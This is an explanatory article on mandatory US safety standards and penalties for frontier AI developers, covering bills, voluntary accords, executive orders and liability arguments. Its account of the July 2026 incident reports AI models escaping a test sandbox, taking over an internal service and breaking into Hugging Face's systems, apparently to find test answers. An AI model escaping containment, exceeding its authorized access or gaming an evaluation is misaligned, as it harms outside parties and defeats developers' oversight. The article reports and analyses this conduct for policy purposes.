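# Mandatory AI safety standards and government penalties for frontier developers

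## Frontier AI, risk evaluation and how federal regulation works

Mandatory AI safety standards are legal requirements that companies building the most capable AI models test them for serious dangers and deal with what they find. Companies that break these requirements face government penalties. In the United States, federal standards are still mostly proposals. As of 6 December 2026, developers run their tests under voluntary commitments and a few state laws, and several bills before Congress would create federal duties and penalties.

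A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers mostly define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which is in force, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI processor from 2023, would need some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 30,000 of those chips would need about 39 days.

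The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. The House bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so if better methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover it. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it required a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

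A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers, which the two texts define differently. Under California's law, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the House bill, it is large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be large under the bill but not under California's law. The bill adds a "very large" tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

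### Catastrophic risk

Frontier safety law covers a much narrower class of harms than the wider debate over AI regulation, which ranges from biased hiring tools to lost jobs. Both the California law and the U.S. House of Representatives bill define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping somebody make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

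Under both texts, the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate AI-assisted thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, though they total $2 billion. Both also exclude risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. On weapons, California's law covers expert-level assistance, while the House bill covers any assistance that is not publicly available and adds cyber weapons. Under either text, a developer's duties depend on the risk of harm and can begin before anyone has been hurt, so it matters a great deal how well the developer can measure that risk.

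### What a risk evaluation consists of

In a risk evaluation, a developer tests and analyzes a model to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards work. The developer chooses a danger, builds or borrows a test for it, decides beforehand what result would be worrying, runs the test, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or keep working on it. Developers write these procedures down in a document usually called a safety framework.

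For example, in a technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can discover and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and the company's other systems.

A test score is hard to interpret without a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets one for cybersecurity: a model reaches the "High" level if, among other things, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. One safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens user requests and model outputs and blocks high-risk requests. OpenAI turns its classifiers off for ExploitGym to measure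 the most the model could do if they failed.

Risk evaluation is less exact than a crash test because the threshold is a verbal description, and someone at the company has to judge whether a set of scores meets it. Both the California law and the House bill initially let the developer choose the thresholds. Testing for a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI discovered.

### The Hugging Face incident

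In July 2026, during ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the models reached the open internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own infrastructure, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and download four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI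 agent system but did not know whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made the connection public on 21 July.

The weeks before the break-in matter as much for regulation as the break-in does. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. The company took the service offline, patched what it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The new intrusion began on 8 July. OpenAI had tested for a dangerous capability and received warnings, but its response to them fell short. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

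The incident also happened before any public release, so a law that applied only when a model goes on sale would not have covered it. California's law covers internal use, but it requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody would have to be reportable on other grounds, such as deception of the developer. The House bill drops the injury condition.

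Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the incident. When it tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Legislators responded within days. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that House members had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language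 to FRONTIER Act*. The incident did not prompt that whole bill. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes that the FRONTIER Act took up one part of a draft its sponsors had already released, and that draft dates from June.

### From statute to penalty

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so binding regulation begins with a statute. A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. The statute specifies who must comply, what they must do, which agency is in charge and which penalties are available. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an executive order cannot by itself create a new fine for a private company.

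Some duties apply directly under the statute, while others apply only after the agency has written rules, also called regulations, which fill in the detail and have the force of law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has both kinds. Its text of 22 July 2026 gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of becoming large if that is later. If the president signed such a bill on 1 February 2027, the rules would be due by 31 July 2027 and the first frameworks by 1 February 2028.

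Those 180 days are tight because the bill requires notice and comment, the ordinary federal procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. This often takes more than a year for a contested rule. If the agency ran late, developers would still have to publish their frameworks on schedule, without yet knowing the official minimum.

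Once the rules are in place, the agency has to find out whether companies follow them. Depending on the statute, it may require regular reports, demand documents, question staff or send inspectors. It may also rely on outside auditors, as the House bill largely does. If the agency finds a violation, it will often contact the company first, and many cases end in a settlement. If a case doesn't settle, the agency can order the company to correct the problem, impose a penalty through its own proceedings if the statute allows it, or go to federal court, commonly with the Justice Department as its lawyer.

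The company can challenge the result in court. Courts ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence, and they can set aside a rule or an order that fails on any of these. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than deferring to the agency's reading. Vague wording is therefore a drawback in a safety statute. The House bill refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers and the regulator could easily disagree about what that requires for a particular model, and a court might make the final decision.

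"Penalty" is used loosely for several sanctions. A civil penalty is money a violator pays to the government without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. A criminal sanction can be a fine or, for a person, prison, and it requires prosecutors to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Private damages are money a court awards to the people or companies harmed, usually in a lawsuit they bring themselves.

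If a developer broke a law requiring it to contain its models during testing, and a break-in like the one in July resulted, the regulator could seek a civil penalty and ask a court to halt further tests until the developer had repaired the sandbox. The hacked company could sue for the cost of cleaning up. Prosecutors would have the hardest task, because most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind, and the developer's staff may not have intended the model to attack anyone.

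### The legal position on 6 December 2026

No federal statute in force places binding safety duties on frontier developers, and existing federal measures are voluntary. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, described it as setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord now has deadlines, including one at the end of December for hiring external safety auditors, but a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*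 (2026) still calls it "nonbinding".

Binding law on frontier safety comes from a few states, including California. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

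All of these bills have little time left to pass in their present form. Any that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the committees that decide which bills move, as Bracy (2026) reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. President Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and the new majorities fall well short of the two thirds needed to override it on their own.

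## How voluntary commitments differ from binding standards

People often tell a voluntary commitment from a binding standard by asking whether a penalty follows when a company breaks it. That works for the clearest cases and fails for many others. A company can face legal action over a promise that no law made it give, and a statute can carry heavy fines while leaving the company to write most of the rule. Five questions sort the cases better:

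- Whom does the rule bind? A voluntary commitment binds the companies that made it. A statute binds every company that fits its definition, including one that would never have agreed.
- Who can change the terms? A company can usually revise its own promise when it likes. Changing a statute takes another statute, and changing a regulation usually takes another round of notice and comment.
- How definite is the requirement? Almost any conduct satisfies "test models carefully", but a company either reports an incident within 15 days or doesn't.
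- Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor the company pays, or an official who can demand documents.
- What follows a breach? It may be bad publicity, the loss of a contract, a court order or a fine.

A standard is binding if the state can enforce it against a developer that never agreed to it. This does not depend on how precise the standard is. The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would be binding even though the phrase is vague, while a pledge to hire an auditor by 31 December is exact but still voluntary.

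### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The sixth company leader was Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Mascellino calls the two-page document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

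Each company promised to take four steps:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that stop the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of making sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
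3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Assign an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

Only six companies made these promises. Amazon and Microsoft signed an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023 but did not sign this one, and a new laboratory could train a frontier model without having promised anything.

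The signatories also control the terms. Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The terms may therefore become stricter, but only as far as the companies accept. The document leaves room for legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and that more would follow.

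Most of the wording is loose. It gives no measure for "robust" controls, and the four steps include no test, score or threshold at which a company must hold a model back. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak control that performed exactly as designed would pass. By contrast, under the June 2026 discussion draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside body would also judge whether the developer's efforts were adequate to address catastrophic risks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

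Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The four steps do not give the government a right to read the auditor's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. But those agencies deal with crimes and foreign threats, which do not include failing to hire an auditor.

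The government has since set up oversight, but without legal powers. Trump at first suggested a committee of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability".

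On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

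The dates make the accord easier to check, since a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges have no date by which the audits must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings until 2028 and still have met every deadline published so far.

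### Cases in between

Several other arrangements are harder to classify, because they are binding in some respects and voluntary in others.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who sets the terms | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise, under the FTC Act | Any company that makes one | The company | The FTC | An order, then fines for violating it |
| Law requiring a developer to follow its own framework | Every developer the law covers | The developer, on topics the law lists | A regulator or outside auditor | A civil penalty |
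| Procurement contract | The contractor | Both parties | The government as customer | Lost business, damages |
| CAISI testing agreement | The developer that signs | Both parties | CAISI | No penalty |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that opt in | Federal agencies | The National Security Agency and others | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Experts appointed by EU officials | EU officials | Action under the EU AI Act |

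Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so it can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If a developer told customers that it tests every model before release to see whether it could help with biological weapons, and then skipped the test, the FTC could bring a case without any AI statute.

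The Federal Trade Commission might not win a deception case against a developer that broke a voluntary safety commitment. A promise of "robust" controls is too vague for anyone to prove false. The developer could also argue that the claim was immaterial because few customers choose a chatbot for its bioweapons testing. If the developer had openly withdrawn the promise first, later customers would not have been deceived. Even a successful first case usually produces an order about future conduct, and the company is fined only if it violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy claims and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

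Section 5 therefore requires companies to be honest about their safety measures, but deception law doesn't require them to have any. A developer that promises nothing faces the least risk under that law. The December deadlines would also be hard to enforce under section 5, because the White House published them and the FTC would probably need a company's own statement to its customers.

Securities law has a similar effect on companies that sell shares. Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock offering, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. If a prospectus described a safety test that the company never ran, investors who lost money could sue over the misstatement. Companies can also be sued under laws that apply whether or not they have made a public commitment. For example, a class action over the Hugging Face break-in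 accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer-fraud law.

A law that makes a developer follow its own safety framework, such as California's SB 53, is binding even though the developer writes much of the content. The June draft in Congress would have had a similar effect, as Future of Privacy Forum explains. A large developer would have to publish a framework covering its thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its internal governance. It would also have to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. Fines would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

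Under that arrangement, a developer could still lower a threshold as long as it published the change and continued to cover the required topics. But it could not ignore a threshold it had left in place, which a purely voluntary framework allows.

In a procurement contract, the government uses its power as a customer. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An agency can write safety tests into a contract like this, withhold payment if the company fails them and switch to another supplier. This usually requires no new statute. But a laboratory that doesn't want government business can ignore the terms, and what the government wants as a buyer may differ from what the public needs.

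A June presidential memo on military AI illustrates the difference. It requires vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it could also mean that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a military system needs permission to fix it.

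In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called CAISI, access to major new models for testing before and after release. Having government experts test the models is a real advantage over an audit by a firm that the developer selects. However, CAISI cannot delay a release or order a repair, so a worrying result leads to a conversation with the developer. Developers are also free not to sign these agreements.

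### The 2026 order on pre-release testing

The White House built a larger voluntary testing program in 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The final order cut the government's preview of new models from the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

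Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the mechanism. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency, or NSA, had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". That made the deadline 1 August. The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting other officials. The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

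- ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- help the government choose those partners, which would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that part authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer could therefore decline to participate and release its model anyway.

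Even so, Ropes & Gray expects some pressure to comply, because voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards of care. For example, in an ordinary negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the claimant can point to what its competitors do. If five leading developers let the NSA test their models and a sixth refuses, the sixth may have trouble justifying its refusal after an accident. This legal consequence would be uncertain and would come only after somebody had been harmed.

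Voluntary rules can also be less open than binding ones. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on where officials set it. With a regulation, the public would ordinarily have that chance through notice and comment.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it is backed by a binding law, the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance with those duties in some other way. A developer that stays out of the American program has no equivalent duty.

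### Whether companies keep their promises

The White House commitments provide the best record so far of voluntary commitments in practice. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do.

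*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

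These scores measure what companies disclosed, not the percentage of promises they kept. A company that guards its weights well but says little about it, since publishing the details could help a thief, would score zero. Another could score well by describing a careful procedure that its staff don't follow. The study does establish that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, which is a serious defect in a system where public pressure is the main sanction.

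The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because the study covered only companies that had signed, and some might have tested their models anyway. The same doubt applies to the September accord. Rugaber and colleagues noted that it includes some measures that the companies were already taking in some form or had promised before. Estimating the effect of a promise would require comparing the companies that made it with similar companies that didn't, or with themselves before they signed. With so few frontier developers, any such comparison would be rough.

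Sixteen companies signed a set of international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting practices that a competitor had already written down, rather than from unsolved scientific problems.

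This study measured the quality of the plans, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. The distinction matters because the Seoul text left companies so much freedom that one could publish a framework on time, score 8% and still have kept its promise to publish.

Signatories and critics can also disagree about what a promise required. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. Google said it was honoring its commitments. No court or agency was responsible for deciding who was right, so the dispute had no official resolution.

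Both studies relied on public documents, which are a poor guide to how a company acts under pressure. OpenAI had published a framework before its models broke into Hugging Face. Staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier and the company had ignored them, according to a New York Times report based on company emails and summarized by Duball. Anyone scoring OpenAI's public statements that spring would have missed this. An auditor with access to internal messages might have found it, but under the September accord the auditor would have reported it to OpenAI's board.

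### Speed, detail and revision

The most obvious practical advantage of voluntary rules is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within 93 days of signing the accord. The June draft in Congress would have given large developers a year from enactment to retain a licensed verifier, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Congress has not enacted it.

The accord is faster partly because it requires so little. A company can hire an auditor without giving it adequate access, and it can write minimum standards that it already meets. Legislators can reduce the delay of rulemaking by writing duties into the statute itself, and in an emergency an agency can sometimes skip notice and comment if it has good cause. Neither option helps while Congress can't agree on a bill, so the accord is worth having in the meantime.

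A stronger advantage of voluntary commitments is that they can be more detailed. Developers know how their models work and which tests are no longer informative, and they can write that knowledge into a safety framework. Many legislators and officials would struggle to do the same. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need latitude to innovate, which includes developing better safety methods as well as more capable models.

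But companies don't always use their knowledge to write detailed promises. The accord is vaguer than most of the bills, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had left useful practices out of their frameworks even when competitors had included them. People outside government can also help write binding rules. Federal law already encourages agencies to adopt technical standards from private standards bodies, and a statute can require each developer to follow the detailed framework it has written.

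The case for easy revision is that AI changes faster than law. A cyber test that was difficult in January may be trivial by June, and a developer can replace it in a day. A regulator might need more than a year, during which the law would require companies to keep running a useless test.

Companies can weaken voluntary commitments as easily as they can strengthen them, and competition gives them a reason to. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Still, if several companies had similar clauses, one release without adequate safeguards could lead all of them to weaken theirs. A binding minimum would remove much of that pressure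 because competitors would have to meet it too. Regulators could preserve most of the flexibility of voluntary commitments by letting developers strengthen their safeguards immediately and requiring approval only to weaken them.

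## Arguments for and against making safety standards mandatory

The usual argument for mandatory standards is about the incentives developers face, whatever their intentions. It runs as follows:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm that its models may cause.
2. Competition penalizes a developer that slows down to reduce that harm.
3. Voluntary promises do not remove this pressure.
4. Damages paid after a catastrophe would come too late or exceed the company's assets.
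5. The state should therefore set safety duties in advance and enforce them.

The first four steps show that developers left alone will probably take too little care. Someone can accept them and still reject the fifth, because a badly informed regulator could make matters worse.

### Harm to other people

Suppose a developer with $300 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $30 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $3 billion. Its shareholders would therefore expect to lose money on a $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $30 billion in expected harm.

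The best objection to mandatory standards is that developers also fail to capture most of the good they do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, developers may already be moving too slowly. For example, a three-month delay in using AI to find a drug would harm patients who need it.

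But Congress can deal with the benefits and the dangers separately, by paying for useful research and requiring tests for specific hazards. The objection is a good reason to keep those tests short and limit them to serious risks.

### Competition between two developers

Imagine two developers, A and B, with equally good models. Each can spend three months on safety tests or release its model at once. Together they will earn $20 billion, which they split equally if they release at the same time. A developer that releases three months before its rival takes $15 billion. An untested release also has an expected accident cost of $4 billion, of which the developer pays $1 billion and other people pay $3 billion. The tests remove this risk and cost only time. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

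| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 14 |
| A releases at once | A 14, B 5 | A 9, B 9 |

A earns more by releasing at once, whatever B does. If B tests, A earns $14 billion rather than $10 billion, and if B doesn't, A earns $9 billion rather than $5 billion. B faces the same choice, so neither tests. Each earns $9 billion when both could have earned $10 billion by testing, and other people bear $6 billion in expected harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

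Now suppose the government imposes a certain penalty of $6 billion on any untested release:

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 8 |
| A releases at once | A 8, B 5 | A 3, B 3 |

A and B now both do better by testing in either case. Any penalty above $4 billion that was certain to be imposed would have this effect. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in the June House draft, would not, because a single violation lasting the whole three months would cost about $90 million. An order holding back the untested model would work without a fine, because a developer that skipped the tests would gain no head start.

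Both developers are richer under the penalty because neither ever has to pay it. This may be why some executives call for a slowdown but don't slow down on their own. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. If the companies agreed to delay their products, they could also violate antitrust law. A statute requiring the delay would avoid that problem.

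The example assumes that customers don't care whether a model is tested. If an untested release cost a developer $5 billion in lost sales, both developers would test without any penalty. This market pressure probably works for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes a client's files. It works less well when the victims are outsiders, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models broke in. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack.

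### Promises between rivals

If A and B both promise to test, each can still earn $14 billion by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. A defender of voluntary commitments can reply that developers compete again with every new generation of models, so if one company breaks its promise this year, its rival will be unwilling to test next year.

A promise between two developers to test their models can hold under some conditions. Suppose that after one developer cheats, neither tests again. Keeping the promise earns $10 billion in every round, while breaking it earns $14 billion once and $9 billion in each later round. Keeping it pays only if a developer values next round's profit at 80% or more of this round's. A company that expects an early lead to become permanent, or that fears running out of money, will value later rounds less. Each company must also be able to notice when the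 other cheats, and studies of the 2023 White House commitments found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies were keeping them.

### Liability as a rival to regulation

The Trump administration's alternative is to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. Under this approach, a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose the cheapest way to do so without government approval.

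*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the standard analysis of the choice between regulating safety and holding companies liable for harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

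Knowledge and administrative costs mostly favor liability over mandatory standards. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and courts act only after someone sues, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones. But checking would be fairly cheap with so few frontier developers, and a company's knowledge helps only if the company acts on it. OpenAI's staff knew more about ExploitGym than any official could have, but they let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

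The other two considerations favor regulation. A company with $300 billion cannot pay for $3 trillion in damage, and no payment can bring back people who have died. Victims may also never find out whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it, and a less forthcoming developer might not have come forward. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways".

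That conclusion applies to frontier AI only if very large accidents are a realistic possibility. If the typical harm were a $10 million hack, a leading developer could pay the damages in full, and liability would be a much stronger option.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed a way around the problem of limited assets. Courts would award punitive damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The proposal requires a small accident to come before the large one, and a jury would have to estimate how bad the accident might have been.

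### What current liability law covers

The administration's position also assumes that existing law would hold developers liable, which is doubtful. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

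Ordinary civil suits also have gaps because courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business using the model, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

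Some lawyers think older doctrines could fill the gap. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai proposed treating some AI development like blasting with dynamite, under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The doctrine builds on an 1868 English ruling that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must answer for the damage. A model that breaks out of a sandbox fits that description well. However, the doctrine does not cover activities in common use, and more and more people use AI agents. Desai answers that a rogue model unavailable to most people is not in common use.

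### Bills and lawsuits on liability

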